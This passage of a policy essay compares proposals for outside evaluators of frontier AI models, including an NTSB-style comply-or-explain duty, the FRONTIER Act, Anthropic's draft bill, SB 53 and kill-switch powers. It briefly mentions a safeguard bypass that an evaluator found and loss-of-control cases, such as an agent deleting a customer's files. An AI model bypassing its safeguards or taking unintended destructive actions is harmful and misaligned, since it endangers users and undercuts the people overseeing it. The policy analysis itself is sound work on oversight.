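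In 2022, for example, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that the mechanism that helps the pilot raise and lower the nose had separated in flight, and that a lock ring was missing from it. The NTSB recommended changes to the maintenance instructions. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, De Havilland Canada, which is responsible for the design, now tells mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism.

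The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, with a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both in a free online database. The duty to reply doesn't apply to companies, so De Havilland Canada wasn't under it when it changed its manual.

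Recipients eventually accept most NTSB recommendations. In 2019 the NTSB said that they had acted favourably on more than 80 percent. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it closed 113 recommendations that year with a satisfactory response and 12 with an unsatisfactory one. That 90 percent acceptance rate covers only closed cases, so recipients that stall don't lower it. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the NTSB considered unacceptable. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by journalists, found that hundreds of recommendations wait for years while agencies debate whether the safety benefits justify the costs.

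The NTSB's work on a collision near Washington in January 2025 shows that the response to its recommendations can be fast or slow. An army helicopter hit an airliner, killing 67 people. Within two months the NTSB called the design of the airspace an intolerable risk and made urgent recommendations, which the secretary acted on immediately. A year after the crash, its final report made 50 recommendations. Six months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

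A duty to reply can't make anyone act, but it establishes who is responsible for not acting. If the department refuses a recommendation and a similar accident follows, anyone can look up the refusal and the reason for it. By contrast, the formal minutes of the L'Aquila meeting are dated the day of the earthquake rather than the day of the meeting.

The NTSB goes well beyond reporting findings. When it calls a risk "intolerable", it is judging how much risk to accept, and when it makes a recommendation, it is telling somebody what to do about that risk. The legitimacy objection has little force against the NTSB because the public department it advises still weighs the costs and gives its reasons, but most AI evaluators have no such department to advise.

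### A duty to comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the recipient of a recommendation has to follow it or publish its reasons for refusing. A version for AI releases would have to bind companies, which the NTSB's rule doesn't do. It could work like this:

1. The evaluator sends the developer its findings and any recommendation by a fixed date before the launch.
2. Before releasing the model, including for use inside the company, the developer accepts each recommendation, accepts part of it or refuses it.
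3. If it refuses, it gives its reasons and the risk threshold it applied, and a named executive signs the reply.
4. Both documents become public at launch. Details that would help attackers go to a government body instead.
5. The evaluator says publicly whether the reply answers its concern.

In the earlier hacking example, the evaluator advised limiting the model to security firms, but the chief executive responded to the known bypass with a stricter filter. Under this rule, the executive would have had to write down why the filter was good enough. If criminals then used the same bypass against a hospital, investigators could compare that explanation with the test results. If the explanation was false, the developer might also have to answer for misleading the public, much as S&P had to answer for its promises of objectivity.

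Ninety days would be too long for a reply, since developers may replace frontier models within months. A week might be enough, though an evaluator with less than a week of access to the model would struggle to send its recommendations in time. The number of replies looks manageable. METR made 17 recommendations about gpt-oss. If evaluators made that many for each of ten models a year, developers would have to send 170 replies, not far above the 132 responses the NTSB reviewed in 2025.

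Some developers have already voluntarily disclosed evaluators' advice and how they responded to it. Anthropic published Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 along with its own response, and OpenAI reported which of METR's recommendations it had adopted. A legal duty to publish the advice would matter most when the developer would prefer not to.

The rule could also apply to an evaluator with a findings-only mandate. The developer would have to say how it had weighed each serious finding and what level of risk it had accepted. This would answer much of the legitimacy objection, because the developer would choose the risk threshold and have to disclose it. But a finding doesn't specify an action, so a developer can reply only that it "takes the result seriously." It is harder to reply vaguely to a recommendation such as "Do not release this model until you have fixed the bypass."

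Lawyers may still fill the replies with stock phrases, but a public body could reject replies that give no real reason. A developer might also choose evaluators that rarely recommend anything, which is another reason to have someone other than the developer assign them.

### When "tested by" becomes a defence

A developer criticized after a disaster will probably mention that outsiders tested the model. If evaluators test every frontier model, the testing itself is not evidence that this one was safe. But it sounds reassuring, and a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care might give it some weight.

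Testing before a release should sometimes count in the developer's defence. Anthropic cited the long testing of Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which is real evidence, but about only one kind of risk. The disputed claim that the government had approved the launch is much weaker evidence.

If an evaluator may only report findings and must keep them confidential, a developer can more easily mislead people by saying just that its model was "tested by" the evaluator, because the evaluator can't point out what the developer has left out. Contracts could require a developer that names its evaluator to publish the main findings and a list of the risks nobody tested. They could also let the evaluator correct misleading claims without asking permission. A law could state that outside testing doesn't transfer responsibility for the release.

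A more drastic remedy might be to treat evaluators' reports like the NTSB's, no part of which can be used in a civil suit for damages under the U.S. Code. Federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 835.2 Definitions*) distinguish the board's report, which includes its probable cause, from the investigators' factual report. This distinction can matter in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge excluded an NTSB report despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

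A similar bar on using AI evaluations as evidence would stop developers from citing a favourable report in their defence, but it would also keep the jury from seeing warnings they had ignored. That loss would be much greater than in transport, because the NTSB writes its report after an accident, too late to warn the company about it. An evaluator can report before the release, and the developer's reply may be the best evidence of what its executives knew when they went ahead.

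## How do current proposals divide measuring, recommending and deciding?

Requiring a developer to reply to its evaluator leaves open what standard the evaluator applies and who steps in if the reply is inadequate. In 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and researchers proposed answers. Five questions help to compare their proposals: who measures a model, who recommends action, who decides, what published standard they use, and where a developer can appeal.

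### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has sponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that it grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

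The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety policies. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would also hire an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they were doing enough about catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they used only internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a specified type.

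Licensed evaluators would have to make recommendations. At least every six months, they would report to the department and the developer at the same time and list the changes they thought necessary. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the evaluator would have another 7 to say whether the response was good enough. But the developer wouldn't need the evaluator's approval to launch a model, and could release several between reports.

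Evaluators would also have to weigh benefits. Under the bill, a developer is doing enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This has the same form as the earlier rule, *p* × *L* < *B*. In that example the government faced an expected cost of $30 billion and benefits of $10 billion, so the model would fail. An evaluator that put the benefits at $40 billion would pass the same model on the same evidence. The department's rules could narrow such differences, but the bill doesn't specify how to value a life or a scientific discovery. Private evaluators would in effect be choosing a risk threshold for the public, but under a mandate from Congress.

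The licensing rules give evaluators a reason to recommend too much. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't made. An evaluator would therefore be safer recommending ten unnecessary fixes than missing a necessary one. The bill would also shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so the licence would be the main thing they had to lose.

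Developers would choose their own evaluators. Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. The history of credit ratings is a reason to be cautious about this, although licensing would exclude the worst evaluators. The department could also order a second assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require second assessments to be random.

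### Who could stop a model?

A licensed evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill and Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) set out what could follow:

1. The secretary may suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
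2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

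The evaluator would warn of a risk, and a public official would decide. An order would have to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction. The developer would therefore learn much more than Anthropic did in June, when it complained that the letter restricting Fable 5 gave no specific details.

The right to appeal is limited. The Commerce Department would hear the first challenge to its own order, and courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could end before any judge reviewed it. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, but the secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order that lapsed. Before making a final order, the secretary would have to apply any methods the department has published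 for judging the risk, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

Anthropic has suggested giving the decision to a judge. In June it called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The threshold for harm would be about the same as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

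The department couldn't then block the model on its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that it would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how much an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

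This draft separates the roles more completely than the FRONTIER Act does, because an evaluator measures, a department asks and a judge decides. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that AI safety advocates still disliked it. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objecting that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. If he is right, the court would consider the harm from false alarms but not from missed dangers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, and expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

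Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the draft to the rules for urgent workplace dangers, which let a court act quickly, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also noted that under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. A court could therefore act fast if the law let it rely on preliminary evidence.

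Both of them have a point about June, when officials acted quickly on evidence that no outsider could check. An order that took effect immediately, followed by a court hearing within a week or so, would address most of both objections.

The bills also differ on which other powers the government could use to restrict a model. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place, so a government that expected to lose in court could still use them as Lutnick did. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary might argue that this limit doesn't cover the danger cited in Lutnick's letter, that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

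That clause could also clash with the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, it might be unclear whether Homeland Security could order one.

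Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer didn't intend. The evidence would then come mostly from investigating what a model had done, and an evaluator's forecast would be needed less. But the definition seems broad, since an agent that deletes a customer's files has also taken a risky action nobody intended.

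Dario Amodei went beyond Anthropic's draft in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, which would let officials act before there was a model to release. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism has some merit, because a developer that helps write the rules can favour standards it already meets and its rivals don't. But Congress can limit the harm to small rivals by exempting them, as the FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds mostly would. OpenAI also has a blueprint for federal rules, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision.

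### California's Senate Bill 53

California passed a law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and can face fines if they don't. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require developers to use any. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the law doesn't require anyone to advise on that decision.

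*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies some power to check. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

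Congress may block California before it can do this. The FRONTIER Act would override Senate Bill 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would too, and Hashim says it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will clarify in the draft that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

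| | Who measures | Who recommends | Who decides | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluator, hired by the developer | The evaluator | The developer, or the commerce secretary in an emergency | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Department hearing, then a court |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluator | The evaluator reports imminent risks, and the Commerce Department asks for an order | A federal judge | Imminent risk of harm above a set size | The developer can argue its case before the judge |
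| Senate Bill 53 | Mainly the developer | Nobody has to | The developer | The developer's own policy | Little need, since the state can't block a release under the law |

### Assessors between the developer and the agency

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Currently, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money.

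They would depend on the government instead. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which already has contracts with these centres, so they would be checking the work of their own sponsor. This would protect assessments well from pressure by developers, but less well from pressure by officials who wanted a particular answer. If the threshold stayed classified, the public also couldn't tell whether an assessment had applied it correctly.

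The federation is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud computing services. A cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against a published list of security controls, often hundreds of them, and reports the remaining risks. The standard report has traditionally included the assessor's recommendation on whether to authorise the service, and a government official then decides. No comparable list of controls exists for frontier models, so research centres that recommended authorising a model would have to rely much more on their own view of acceptable risk.

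Readers also need to know how thoroughly an assessor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Suppose one auditor reads documents for two weeks, another spends six months with the developer's internal data, and both report that the developer kept its promises. Readers could use the levels to see that the second report deserves more trust.

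A level describes how rigorous the audit was, so even a very dangerous model could receive a high one. Some customers would probably still read "level 4" as a safety grade, as investors relied on AAA credit ratings. Auditors could make this less likely by always printing the level next to their conclusion.

### Opinions against a published standard

An evaluator has to decide how much risk is too much before it can write "do not release this model", but it can take the threshold from the developer's published policy if it only reports whether the model meets that policy.

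In the earlier hacking example, the model scored 42 percent and the evaluator found a way past its safeguards. Suppose the developer had promised in its policy to withhold any model that scored above 40 percent until its safeguards survived a week of expert attack. The evaluator could report that the model doesn't meet the policy's conditions for release, without weighing the benefits to security firms against the harm to small companies. The developer would then have to delay the launch, break its promise or change its policy, and outsiders could see which it chose.

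This kind of opinion is easier to check and appeal than free-standing advice. A second evaluator that disagrees must have found different facts or read the policy differently, and can't disagree just because it is more cautious. A developer can also object to something specific, such as the evaluator's decision to count a particular run as a success.

The policy has to be precise for this to work. A score from only 50 attempts is uncertain, so a policy that sets a limit of 40 percent should specify whether the limit applies to the score or to the highest true rate consistent with it. If the model had succeeded 15 times, its score would be 30 percent but its true rate could be as high as 44 percent, so it would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. If the policy doesn't specify the rule, the evaluator has to choose one, and its opinion becomes more like free-standing advice.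 METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit, a broader kind of compliance review than METR's voluntary one. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own policy, explain any serious deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor could do this without judging whether any model should be on the market. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

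### When the developer writes the standard

A favourable compliance review offers little reassurance if the policy is lax. If the policy in the hacking example had set the limit at 90 percent, the same model would have complied on that test, and the developer could have truthfully advertised the result. A customer who saw the advertisement but not the limit would know less about the danger than one who saw only the 42 percent score.

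Penalties for breaking a policy can encourage developers to write weaker policies with vaguer wording. A developer that promises to keep its models below 20 percent breaks that promise if it releases one at 25 percent, while a rival that promises only "appropriate measures" may break nothing by releasing one at 60 percent.

Developers can also change their policies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have up to 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons, so it could raise its limit and release the model before explaining why. A simple remedy would be to make any change that loosens a policy wait 60 days before taking effect, while letting developers tighten their policies immediately.

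The FRONTIER Act would do more than Senate Bill 53 to prevent weak policies, because the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days and review these every year. California leaves developers more freedom. When Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. Such laws still make it harder for companies to abandon good practices when competition gets tougher, but an evaluator will seldom have reason to object under a standard that every developer already meets.

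A strict standard can still miss a danger. Suppose criminals use a model to break into 200 small companies in separate attacks that cost $3 million each. The total is $600 million, but no single incident comes near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, and nobody is hurt. An evaluator that foresaw this wouldn't have to refer it to the commerce secretary, and the developer might not have broken its own policy. The evaluator could warn people only if its contract let it give free-standing advice. It should label that advice as its own judgment so that readers don't mistake it for a finding that the developer broke a rule.
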